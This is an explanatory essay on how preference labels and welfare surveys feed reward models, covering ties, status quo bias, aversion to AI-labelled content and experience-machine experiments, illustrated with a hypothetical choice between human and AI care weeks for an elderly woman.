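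Ratings collected alongside choices can show whether both options are good or both are bad, which Bradley-Terry scores can't. In the regulation survey, even the less popular kinds of proposal got average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so respondents often supported proposals they hadn't chosen. In the hiring study, acceptability ratings put the attributes in much the same order as the choices did (a rank correlation of 0.89), which suggests that forcing a choice didn't distort the ranking much.

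Researchers can also ask how much better the chosen option is. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Answers of "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested their reward models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the labels more consistent but excludes close calls, and welfare comparisons between two decent ways of caring for someone may well be close.

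### When respondents see no difference

A forced choice gives respondents no way to say that two options are equally good. Developers who collect such answers often discard them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. Among closely matched pairs of chatbots, the median share of ties was 21%, and excluding ties made the differences between chatbots look larger than they were.

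A standard way to use ties comes from the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who published it in 1967. They assumed that people can't perceive differences below some threshold α and report a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than that. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set it out, with d as the gap r(A) − r(B), the probabilities are

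P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With α at zero, ties disappear and this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

Suppose 50 of 100 respondents say that the woman would be better off in Week A, 20 say Week B, and 30 see no difference. The first equation gives σ(d − α) = 0.5, so d and α are equal. The second gives σ(−2α) = 0.2, so both are 0.69. Other ways of handling the same 30 people produce different gaps:

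| Treatment of the 30 ties | Gap in favour of Week A |
|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.69 |
| Count each as half a vote for each week | 0.62 |
| Discard them | 0.92 |
| Force a choice, and all 30 pick the familiar week | 1.39 |

The 30 people in the last row think the woman would do equally well in either week, so a slight unease about machines is enough to decide their answers. Forcing them to choose doubles the gap, and the reward model learns from their unease as if it were a view about her welfare. A "no difference" button would let them answer accurately, although some might still prefer to choose one of the weeks.

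Annotators who can't judge a comparison should have a separate button from the one for ties. Without it, someone who has no idea what Week B would be like may press the tie button, and training on that label will push the two scores together as if that person had judged the weeks equal. Contractors in the video experiments created the same problem by drawing a zero for both "no apple in view" and "can't tell". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators separate buttons for a tie and for "Both bad / cannot judge". For imagined lives, it would be better to split the second button as well, so that "both weeks are bad for her", which is a welfare judgement, is recorded separately from "I can't tell".

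There is less evidence on how much ties improve training. Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary preference training made a language model perform worse, but that training with the Rao-Kupper model avoided this. But they picked the tied pairs using automatic scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but it didn't use ties marked by people either.

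### What randomisation leaves mixed

Randomisation separates the effect of the AI system from the effects of the other attributes in the experiment, but not from the effects of what respondents infer when they read that an AI system is involved. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives the example of a political candidate's race, from which voters may guess the candidate's party. The AMCE of race includes the effect of that guess, and randomisation alone can't separate the two. Respondents who read that an AI system provides the care may similarly guess that the woman will be lonely or that the equipment will break down. Those guesses at least concern her welfare, and researchers can reduce them by adding company and breakdowns as attributes.

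Unfamiliarity is harder to remove. In the care example, every AI-run week is unfamiliar to respondents and every human-run week is familiar. If the fitted weight on the AI system is −0.9, it could reflect entirely a belief that AI care is worse for the woman, entirely unfamiliarity, or any mix of the two. All of these would fit the labels equally well.

When both options involve AI, a penalty that applies equally to each cancels out, because the model uses only the difference between their scores. The penalty therefore doesn't distort the rankings of ethical principles or care robots. For the same reason, neither study can show whether people would be better off with an AI system or with a human, which a family choosing between Week A and Week B needs to know.

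The hiring study compares systems where a human decides with systems where the AI decides alone, and three-quarters of its respondents said that an AI system had evaluated them before. A human decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 26.9 points among those respondents and by 28.2 points among the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). If unfamiliarity with AI were the main reason for wanting a human, the experienced respondents should have cared noticeably less. This is weak evidence against a large unfamiliarity penalty in hiring, because the study did not assign experience at random. Some applicants may have got used to AI screening and also learned to dislike it, and the two changes could cancel out.

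## How do economists estimate what matters for welfare from choices between imagined lives?

A question about Week A and Week B has to mention the AI system, which may itself put people off. Economists have a method that could avoid this. They ask people to choose between small changes in things that matter in almost any life, such as health, companionship or financial security, and estimate from the choices how much weight people give each one. In principle, developers could use these weights to score a week of AI care without asking anyone to choose an AI system.

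In *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million such choices about 126 things people might want from life. Three of these economists, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball, had already tried the method in a survey published in 2014. They also worked on the 2012 study of choice and expected happiness, which helps to show how far choices reflect welfare.

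### How choices turn into weights

The economists call the things that matter aspects of well-being. They assume that a person's utility, or how well off she is by her own standards, depends on her level of each aspect, which she can rate from 0 to 100. When the levels change only slightly, the change in utility is roughly a sum:

change in utility ≈ M₁Δ₁ + M₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ is the number of points by which an aspect changes, and M is its marginal utility, the benefit of one more point. Someone choosing between a rise in one aspect and a rise in another should pick the rise with the larger M × Δ.

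Suppose a woman is choosing between improvements in two aspects from the surveys, "Your sense of control over your life" and "You not being lonely". She prefers 2 more points of control to 4 more points of not being lonely, but she prefers 8 more points of not being lonely to 2 more points of control. When the choice is between 2 points of control and 6 points of not being lonely, she can't decide. Then 2 × M(control) equals 6 × M(not lonely), so a point of control is worth three times as much to her as a point of not being lonely.

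People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model gives a probability:

P(control) = Φ((ln(M₁ / M₂) + ln(Δ₁ / Δ₂)) / s)

Control is aspect 1 and not being lonely is aspect 2. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same S shape as the logistic function, and s measures how erratic the person's answers are. If s is 1, the woman chooses 2 points of control over 4 points of not being lonely 66% of the time, over 6 points 50% of the time, and over 8 points 39% of the time.

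This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, but the labels carry more information because the researchers set the size of each change. They can therefore find the rate at which people stop trading one aspect for another. The weights are still only relative. Multiplying all the woman's weights by ten wouldn't change her choices, so her choices can't show whether she would gain more from a change than her neighbour would.

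### What people gave most weight

For the 2014 survey, the economists gathered 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, and added some of their own. About 4,600 Americans each saw 30 pairs of imagined futures. The futures in each pair differed on two to six aspects, each slightly, somewhat or much higher in one future than in the other. In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their family, followed by their family's happiness, their own health, and being a good, moral person. Life satisfaction ranked eleventh. When they voted on imagined national policies, they gave the most weight to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power.

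"Somewhat higher" may mean different things to different people, and the economists analysed all the answers as if they came from one person. The 2025 survey dealt with both problems. Benjamin and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 3,358 passed the quality checks. Respondents first rated their own lives on three aspects, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those ratings, such as a rise from 58 to 62. In about half the choices, both options made something worse. Respondents could also say that a choice made no sense, for instance because they saw the two aspects as closely linked or were indifferent between the options.

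The final ranking is based on the 896 people who answered questions about all 126 aspects. They made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each. Family well-being, financial security and health ranked highest, and the leading aspects typically had 5 to 20 times the weight of the average aspect. Life satisfaction had only about twice the average weight. Status, helping others and global public goods ranked near the bottom.

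Among parents, "Your children's health" had 67 times the average weight. But no question set more than 8 points of one aspect against 1 point of another, so this figure depends on chains of comparisons and on the model's assumptions about errors. The exact number is therefore less believable than the finding that children's health came first.

### Differences between people

People differed a great deal in what they wanted. Even for the standard happiness and life satisfaction questions, where people agreed unusually well, someone one standard deviation above the average gave 1.8 to 2.6 times the typical weight. Demographics explained little of this variation. The only clear difference between women and men was that women gave more weight to not feeling anxious, and income and education made no clear difference. A reward model given every respondent's age, sex and income would therefore still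 miss most of the variation.

Weights also depend on what people already have. For many aspects, people with low levels valued an extra point more. Benjamin and colleagues explain that a low level can have two causes. One woman may rate her companionship at 30 because nobody visits, and another because she likes to be alone. An extra visitor would do more for the first woman.

This matters for the care example because the survey's respondents were more likely than the general population to be under 50. Older respondents gave physical health more weight than younger ones, probably because they had less of it. But the weights on feeling calm and having enough time with loved ones barely changed with age, so some of the weights might carry over to an 82-year-old.

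### How far to trust the answers

Careless answers were a problem in the 2014 survey. The weights of the fastest sixth of respondents, who took less than eight minutes, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.32 with those of slower groups, whereas the slower groups' weights correlated at 0.76 to 0.89 with one another. The economists left the fastest group out of their main results.

People may also put family first because it sounds better than wanting a high income. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which aspects someone might pretend not to want. The answers explained 15% of the variation in the average weights, and adjusting for them left the ranking almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). However, the question was about wants people would hide, so it may have missed wants they would exaggerate.

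The economists also asked people directly how important each aspect was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithms of the weights, which rose to 0.93 when the question asked how much people would give up to get more of the aspect. Because the relationship is with logarithms, a rise of one step on the study's standardised importance scale went with a weight more than four times as large. If developers used importance ratings directly as weights in a reward model, they would give far too little weight to the most valued aspects.

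All this shows that people give similar answers to similar questions, but they may still be unable to judge a life they have never led. The economists acknowledge that people may not be able to fully imagine some of the changes.

### When choice and expected happiness part

The aspect surveys ask people what they would choose. In the 2012 study, choices usually matched expected happiness, but how often depended heavily on the decision. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students to imagine choosing between a free apple and a free orange, only 5% of those who expected one to make them happier said they would choose the other. The economists included this question as a check because little besides enjoyment was at stake.

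The answers were very different for a choice between two summer internships. Benjamin and colleagues described one as extremely interesting but no help to the student's career, and the other as probably boring but useful for getting a job. Among students who saw a difference in happiness, 62% expected to be happier in the interesting one, but 70% would choose the boring one. A reward model trained on the choices would score the boring internship 0.85 higher than the interesting one, while a model trained on expected happiness would score it 0.49 lower.

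In all seven scenarios that traded money against something else, such as time, friends or a shorter commute, people also favoured money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. Asking the same people both questions may encourage them to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked separate groups the two questions, the average difference fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so most of it remained.

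It isn't obvious which answer is the better guide to welfare. A student who picks the boring internship may be right that a good job matters more than an enjoyable summer. Or she may be giving too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as pay, and too little to how she will feel, a mistake some psychologists call lay rationalism. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in the students' choices. Adding 11 other aspects, including purpose, health and social status, raised this only to 41%. The remaining 59% may be noise, or it may come from aspects that nobody asked about. In a choice between human and AI care, unease about machines could be one such aspect.

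Some choices also concern someone else's welfare rather than the chooser's. Children's health, for example, had the largest weight in the 2025 survey. A mother who would give up much of her own comfort for it is telling researchers what she wants, which may differ from what is best for her. Benjamin and colleagues expect such differences to be small in their surveys. That seems reasonable for sleep or freedom from pain, but less so for the aspects with the largest weights.

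Having to choose can also change how a person feels about the result. Someone might share money equally because she would feel guilty about keeping it, yet be happiest if another person decided to give her all of it. Similarly, a daughter might choose Week A to avoid the guilt of leaving her mother with a machine, but be content with Week B if a doctor arranged it. Her choice would then be weak evidence of which week is better for either of them.

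### Objections to an index built on preferences

Part of the appeal of using preferences is that each person decides what is good for her. To take this seriously, researchers would have to use her own weights and include everything she cares about. They would also have to let aspects interact, since losing her health might change how much she values achievement. This would take an impossible number of questions, because 126 aspects at just four levels each give about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible lives to rank.

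In the 2014 survey, the economists avoided the problem by asking only about changes from people's present lives, ignoring interactions and pooling everyone's answers. They conceded that pooling was hard to justify, since it can mean judging someone's life by priorities they don't share. Health economists made a different compromise with ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that covers only stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. With four levels each, these give 1,024 possible lives, few enough to build a score from 0 to 1 that allows comparisons between people. But ICECAP-A also uses pooled weights.

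The 2025 survey partly addresses the objection about pooling by estimating separate weights for each person. However, these estimates still depend partly on the group average, and the model still ignores interactions. It is also true that few people would answer 640 questions before choosing a care service.

A deeper objection is that answers to hypothetical questions are a weak basis for measuring welfare. People may give the answers they think they should. In the 2014 survey, social status and power over others got slightly negative weights, although other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. The economists accept that stated preferences are biased, but they would rather rely on people's own answers than on experts' opinions about what matters. They also suggest that people may answer more thoughtfully when nothing is at stake, so their answers could be a better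 guide to welfare than their behaviour.

In the later paper, Benjamin and colleagues add that people making imaginary choices tend to overstate how much they would pay for a product, but not how much extra they would pay for a better version. One experiment they cite is about beef steaks, which shoppers know well, so it gives little reason to trust people's answers about a week of AI care.

### Scoring a week of AI care

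In the original care example, Week B has higher ratings for both care and company, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights are, as long as both are positive. The weights matter when each week is better in some way. Suppose Week B raises the woman's sense of control by 4 points but lowers her rating for not being lonely by 6. With the earlier weights of 3 for control and 1 for not being lonely, she gains 12 and loses 6, so Week B comes out ahead by 6. The questions used to estimate the weights never mentioned machines, so a dislike of machines can't have affected the weights.

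Leaving out an aspect can reverse the result. If the woman also values contact with real people at 2 per point, and Week B lowers it by 5 points, she loses another 10 and Week A comes out ahead by 4. But adding contact risks counting the same loss twice, since loneliness may already include some of it. The economists proposed testing for this by checking whether people value two improvements together as much as the sum of their separate values. If a point of contact is worth 2 and a point of not being lonely is worth 1, but a one-point improvement in both is worth only 2.5, the two aspects overlap.

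Contact with reality is especially easy to leave out of the surveys. Many of the aspects they cover are feelings, such as a "sense of purpose" or a "sense of control", and a woman could feel in control while an AI system made every decision for her. The 2014 list included freedom from being lied to, deceived or betrayed, which came 23rd in choices about people's own lives. But some people would say that a woman whose companion is a machine is missing something real, even if she knows it is a machine and so isn't being deceived.

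The size of the change is another difficulty. The economists kept to small changes partly because they thought people would find it harder to judge lives far from their own, and a move from human to AI care could be a very large change. If extra points of an aspect become less valuable as a person gets more of it, the simple sum exaggerates large gains and understates large losses. A fall in the total would still mean the woman is worse off, provided the weights are her own and the list is complete, but a rise wouldn't guarantee that she is better off.

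Finally, someone has to estimate how much control and company the woman would have in Week B. People who already live with AI care can rate their own lives, but those who chose it may like it more than she would. If researchers ask the general public instead, the unfamiliarity of AI care can still affect the score. A respondent who finds Week B eerie may predict that the woman would feel lonely and powerless, and Week B would then get a low score even if the weights were accurate.

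## What besides welfare moves people against an unfamiliar option?

Respondents might reject Week B for reasons other than its ratings for care and company, and only some of those reasons concern how well the woman would live. Suppose the question adds that she has Week A now and could move to Week B.

| Cause | What a respondent might think | What it shows about her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo effect | Week A is what she has, so leave it alone | Nothing, if the description as current is all that moved the choice |
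| Unfamiliarity penalty | I've never known a life like that and it makes me uneasy | Nothing if it is only unease; disputed if it reflects unknown risks |
| Dislike of AI as a source | Kind words from a machine are worth less | Disputed: it matters if she would feel the same |
| Costs of changing over | She would have to learn to use the equipment | Evidence that she would be worse off, at least for a while |
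| Doubt about the benefit | Those ratings won't hold for her | Evidence, if the doubt is well founded |
| Moral concern for others | The care worker would lose her job | Nothing about her, though it may be a good moral reason |
| Considered value | She should have real people around her | Disputed: it depends on what welfare is |

A welfare judgement should include the burdens of switching and any well-founded doubts about the ratings. But respondents who raise them may be answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. If the question is about an ordinary week once the woman has settled in, the trouble of learning to use the equipment doesn't count. And if the researchers want people to take the ratings as given, someone who doubts them is judging a different scenario.

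Moral concern leads to error only when someone reads it as a judgement about the woman's welfare. A respondent's worry about the care worker's job should probably count in a reward model for public policy, but not in one for the woman's welfare.

Wanting real company is harder to classify. Hedonists think only the quality of a person's experiences makes her life go well or badly, so in their view human company matters only for how it feels. Other philosophers think friendship or contact with reality is good in itself, in which case she could be worse off in Week B without feeling it. The standard test of this disagreement is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they want while cutting them off from reality.

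### Two explanations for the same answers

A simple model includes three of these influences. Let Δw be how much better respondents think the new option is for the person who lives with it, n the unfamiliarity penalty and s the status quo effect. The log-odds of choosing the new option, which are the logarithm of the share who choose it divided by the share who don't, are then

log-odds = Δw − n − s

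The log-odds are the same as the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model, so they are −0.85 when 30 of 100 respondents choose Week B. Here are two sets of values that produce this result:

| What respondents are like | Δw | n | s | Log-odds of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They think B is worse for her and have no aversion to it | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| They think B is better for her but are averse to it | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.85 |

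Both sets predict that 30% of people will choose Week B, so collecting more labels can't distinguish between them. Adding the same number to Δw and n never changes the total, so infinitely many other sets fit too. Varying the ratings, as in a conjoint experiment, wouldn't isolate n, because every AI-run week would still be unfamiliar. To estimate s, researchers need at least one more framing, such as a version in which the woman already has Week B.

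The labels do set a lower limit on Δw if n and s are never negative. In the care example, that limit is −0.85, which rules out little. If 60% of respondents had chosen Week B, it would be 0.41. A majority for the unfamiliar option is therefore better evidence about welfare than a majority against it. This reasoning fails if some people like an option because it is new, since n is negative for them.

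Of the remaining causes, costs and well-founded doubts belong in Δw, while concern for the care worker needs its own term. Someone who thinks real company is part of a good life would include it in Δw, but a hedonist would treat it as another influence to remove. They could disagree about Δw even if they agreed on every experimental result.

### Describing an option as the status quo

There is good evidence that s is often above zero. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student had to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some students read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the available investments and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax and commission. Each student saw only one version of each decision.

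Students usually chose an option most often when it was the status quo and least often when a different option was the status quo. In a separate question, they imagined running a firm that could move between an older office and a better-located one, with the new landlord paying for the move. On average, students valued the better office at about 10% of the rent if their firm was in the older one, and at about 22% if their firm was already in the better one.

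To summarise the choices, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line:

SQ = 0.17 + 0.83 × NEUT

NEUT is the share of people who choose an option when the wording is neutral, and SQ is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the status quo gets about 59%. This is an advantage of 0.36 in log-odds, the value of s in the second row above.

The line also implies that s varies with an option's support under neutral wording. If that support is 30%, it rises to 42% when the option is presented as the status quo, a shift of 0.52 in log-odds. If it is 70%, it rises to 75%, a shift of 0.26. The model above uses a single value of s, so it is at best an approximation.

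The result has mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants. Three of the four supported the effect: how to divide a road safety budget, which investment to hold and which college job to take. In the budget decision, the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. Participants chose among four options, so this figure doesn't convert directly into a value of s for a pairwise comparison.

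The exception was the colour of a new car, which showed little sign of an effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and she knows what she will get. Changing jobs might mean moving house, making new friends and finding out too late that the work is dull. If they are right, part of the status quo effect comes from burdens and risks that respondents read into the scenario, and that part belongs in Δw. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference.

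Inferred switching costs probably can't explain the whole preference for the current option, because people also showed it when the scenario ruled out those costs and gave no extra information about that option. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, may contribute. If Week A is the starting point, losing the neighbour's visit may count for more than gaining a companion who is always available. People also tend to regret harm more when it follows from acting than when it follows from leaving things alone. A daughter might keep Week A to avoid that regret or to avoid guilt.

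People may apply a similar standard to society as a whole. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (2024) reports three studies in which people wanted more justification for changing society than for keeping it as it was. This could affect how people compare whole care systems, even when nobody in the scenario has to change her own routine.

### Technology from before the respondent was born

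An option can also seem strange without being a change from the status quo. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, tested this with aerogel, a very light synthetic material that few people have heard of. They told all participants that aerogel was now widely used, but told some that it was invented 15 years before they were born and others that it was invented 15 years after. Participants then rated its effect on society from −3 to 3. Those who were told it was invented before their birth gave ratings 0.25 standard deviations higher.

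In three further studies, people's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. These results are harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign how old people are when a technology is invented.

*Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (Wu, 2025), self-published in December, repeated the aerogel experiment and did not find the effect. Among the 396 people analysed, the average rating was 1.15 for the older aerogel and 1.04 for the newer one. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30 (p = 0.33). Excluding people who already knew about aerogel or misremembered its date made little difference to the result.

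That interval includes the original 0.25, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect of that size. A study with 396 people would detect it only about 70% of the time. Given both experiments, the effect is probably small and may not exist.

Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence of an unfamiliarity penalty. Most participants had no experience of aerogel whichever date they read, so the experiment varied its stated age rather than their familiarity with it. It also asked about society rather than anyone's own life. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023) reports more direct evidence that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts young people. But experience could do this by making people comfortable with the technology or by teaching them that it is harmless. The second would be a better-informed judgement rather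 than the loss of an unfamiliarity penalty.

### The same words with a different label

Researchers can isolate dislike of AI as a source by keeping a text the same and changing who supposedly wrote it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used this method with 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants rated the advice on a five-point scale after it was labelled as human or AI, regardless of who had written it.

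In their first experiment, the label had no significant effect by the strict standard they had set (p < 0.01), though average ratings were slightly lower under the AI label on all four measures. The final sample of 641 people excluded 288 who couldn't recall what the instructions had told them about authorship. In the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Among 500 people, advice labelled as human was rated 3.91 for overall quality, and advice labelled as AI was rated 3.60.

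The actual author affected ratings about twice as much as the label did. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 and the human advice 3.46, regardless of label. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore learn mostly from the text, but it would also learn a smaller penalty for the AI label.

In the second experiment, the AI label also reduced ratings of emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08. Participants rated whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to those of the person seeking advice. Someone who thinks AI systems have no emotions should give a lower rating under the AI label, so this drop needn't be a bias. The drop in overall quality, which participants rated by whether they would be satisfied with the advice, is harder to justify. But they might reasonably be less satisfied with sympathy if they believe nobody feels it.

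Other experiments also find a penalty when people know that content comes from AI, though it varies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that outsiders rated AI replies 0.65 points higher for compassion than human ones when they didn't know the source, but only 0.27 points higher when they did. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

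Labels about the source can also raise ratings. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher with an "Expert" label than with no label. This difference isn't evidence that people dislike AI, because neither version carried an AI label.

Leaving out the source may not solve the problem, because respondents who want to know it may guess. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) said they strongly preferred online comments labelled as human, or as human with AI assistance, and they ranked comments with no stated source last. But in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, unlabelled advice got nearly the same ratings as advice labelled as human.

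The comparison itself may also increase the penalty. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A choice between Week A and Week B always presents such a mix, so it could provoke more distrust than a description of Week B alone.

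It also matters whether the person judging is the one who receives the support. Wenger and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people described their own troubles and rated the replies they got. In both, an AI label made the replies seem less empathetic. If a reply comforts the recipient less because she knows it came from a machine, a welfare judgement should reflect that. An outsider's distaste is weaker evidence about her welfare, since she might not share it.

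In Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each, knowing that they would later receive real replies to some of them. They chose a human 58.4% of the time, but then rated the AI replies slightly higher for empathy and making them feel heard. Across the studies, AI replies did not reliably seem more authentic than high-quality human ones or make people feel more connected to the responder. Some participants may have chosen a human for that connection, which would be a considered value. Others may have found AI replies unsettling, but the researchers didn't ask about this and say that such questions might have measured unfamiliarity.

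### When caution is reasonable

Some aversion to unfamiliar options makes sense even for someone who cares only about the woman's welfare. Xiao and colleagues summarize the reasons other researchers have given. When people know little about the alternatives, an arrangement that has worked so far will probably keep working, and they and perhaps many others have already judged it acceptable. Searching for something better also takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the current arrangement is good enough.

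The care ratings show how this could justify choosing Week A. Suppose a respondent expects Week B to give the woman 9 out of 10 for care if it goes well, but only 2 if the equipment proves unreliable in her home. If p is the chance that it goes badly, her expected rating under Week B is 9 − 7p. Week A gives her 7, which is higher if p is above about 29%. A respondent who thinks the risk is 40% can therefore pick Week A without bias. The choice is even easier to defend if the care worker would take another job and the woman couldn't go back.

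This defence has limits. An arrangement may have lasted because it is cheap for the council or convenient for her family, not because it is good for her. If the ratings already include homes where the equipment failed, lowering them for that risk counts it twice. And if she could try Week B for a week and then return to Week A, the risk is more a reason for a careful trial than for refusal.

Caution should also fade as evidence comes in. If a thousand households tried Week B and the equipment failed in only 5% of them, a respondent who had feared a 40% risk would have good reason to change her mind. A reward model fitted to her earlier answer would still score Week B as though the risk were 40%, unless its developers told respondents about the trial and collected new labels.

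## What happens when the experience machine question is asked in different ways?

Someone who turns down Nozick's experience machine may think it offers a worse life, or may only dislike its strangeness, as with Week B. Researchers have put the question to students, online workers and professional philosophers in more than a dozen versions, changing who chooses, which life the person already has and how pleasant each life is. It is probably the best-studied question about welfare under an unfamiliar technology.

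Nozick described the machine in 1974 and again in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Anyone may use one, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. People who connect stay connected for life and forget that they made the choice. Nozick asks whether you would connect.

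Nozick expected most people to refuse to connect to the machine. *Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) lists some of what he thought they would miss, such as actually doing things rather than only having the experience of doing them. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that of 79 first-year students given the 1974 version, 84% preferred reality and 16% would connect.

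Philosophers have long used this reaction to argue against hedonism. The machine offers more pleasure, so a hedonist has to say that it offers a better life. If most people still refuse, something besides pleasure matters to them. They could be wrong that it makes their lives go better, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that people care about reality because contact with reality is good for them. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals equally well.

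In the earlier formula, Δw − n − s, Δw is the judged advantage of life in the machine. Nozick's argument works only if Δw is negative. His critics say that unfamiliarity, the status quo effect and some misunderstandings could lead people to refuse the machine even if Δw is not negative.

### Starting inside the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 in each group. He told one group nothing about their real lives and gave the other two groups a description:

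- Told nothing, 54% chose to return to reality and 46% stayed.
- Told that they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% chose reality and 87% stayed.
- Told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose reality and 50% stayed.

The 13% comes from the prison version, though summaries sometimes present it as the general result for people who start inside the machine. Almost any theory of welfare would favour a pleasant simulation over a real prison.

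The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and rich. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. But with only 24 students, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 31% to 69%. The real life in Monaco was also unfamiliar, and choosing it might have meant losing everyone the student knew. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests risk aversion, along with the status quo effect, as a possible influence on these choices.

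The students who were told nothing provide some evidence for Nozick. For them, reality was the unfamiliar option and the machine was the status quo, yet slightly more than half chose reality. A rough calculation combines their answers with those of Weijers's students. Let a be the total push from unfamiliarity and the status quo, and suppose it is equally strong in both directions. It counts against the machine when people start in reality, and in its favour when they start inside:

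Δw − a = ln(13 / 66) = −1.62

Δw + a = ln(11 / 13) = −0.17

The solution is a = 0.73 and Δw = −0.90. If a were zero, about 29% of people would choose the machine, which is more than 16% but still a minority.

The calculation treats Δw as the same in both studies, which can't be quite right, because Nozick's machine offers a wonderful life, while De Brigard's students could only keep their ordinary one. A hedonist should expect Δw to be well above zero in Nozick's version and near zero in De Brigard's, so a negative average still counts against hedonism. But the samples came from different universities, and a change in wording had a large effect. When De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life the student had known, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

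### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose which one to spend the rest of his life in, and he won't remember choosing.

In the scenario, you have also tried a machine yourself, and it felt as though you were making your own decisions and facing hard situations. The question is what would be best for Boris to do for himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. The answer is close to a welfare judgement, whereas the answer to "Would you connect?" is only a choice.

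About 55% chose the machine for Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports 54.5% of a sample of 82, but no whole number of people out of 82 gives that percentage. Weijers's own notes put the sample at 77, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.

Two other scenarios lie between Nozick's version and this one. In one, the respondent chooses for herself, but with the clearer description of the machine. In the other, she chooses for a stranger who currently lives in reality. In slides for a workshop, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the total rise of 40 percentage points into steps:

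| Change to the question | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant factors from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choose for a stranger instead of yourself | 12 points |
| Let the stranger have spent half his life in each | 12 points |

Counting up from 16% would put the middle scenarios at roughly 32% and 44%. These figures are approximate because the slides cover more than one round of the experiment.

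The last step is the most direct test of the status quo effect. Weijers reports exact counts for this step from an earlier round in 2011, when 45 of 93 students chose the machine for a stranger living in reality and 75 of 124 chose it for one who had lived in both. The log-odds of choosing the machine were 0.49 higher in the second case, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 1.03. This is compatible with both no effect and the status quo advantage of 0.36 from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's line.

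Even this step changes more than the status quo. A man who has spent half his life in the machine knows what it is like, so the new wording may also reduce worries about unfamiliarity. The respondents themselves still don't know what it is like, because they have only read that they once tried a machine.

### Pills and real relationships

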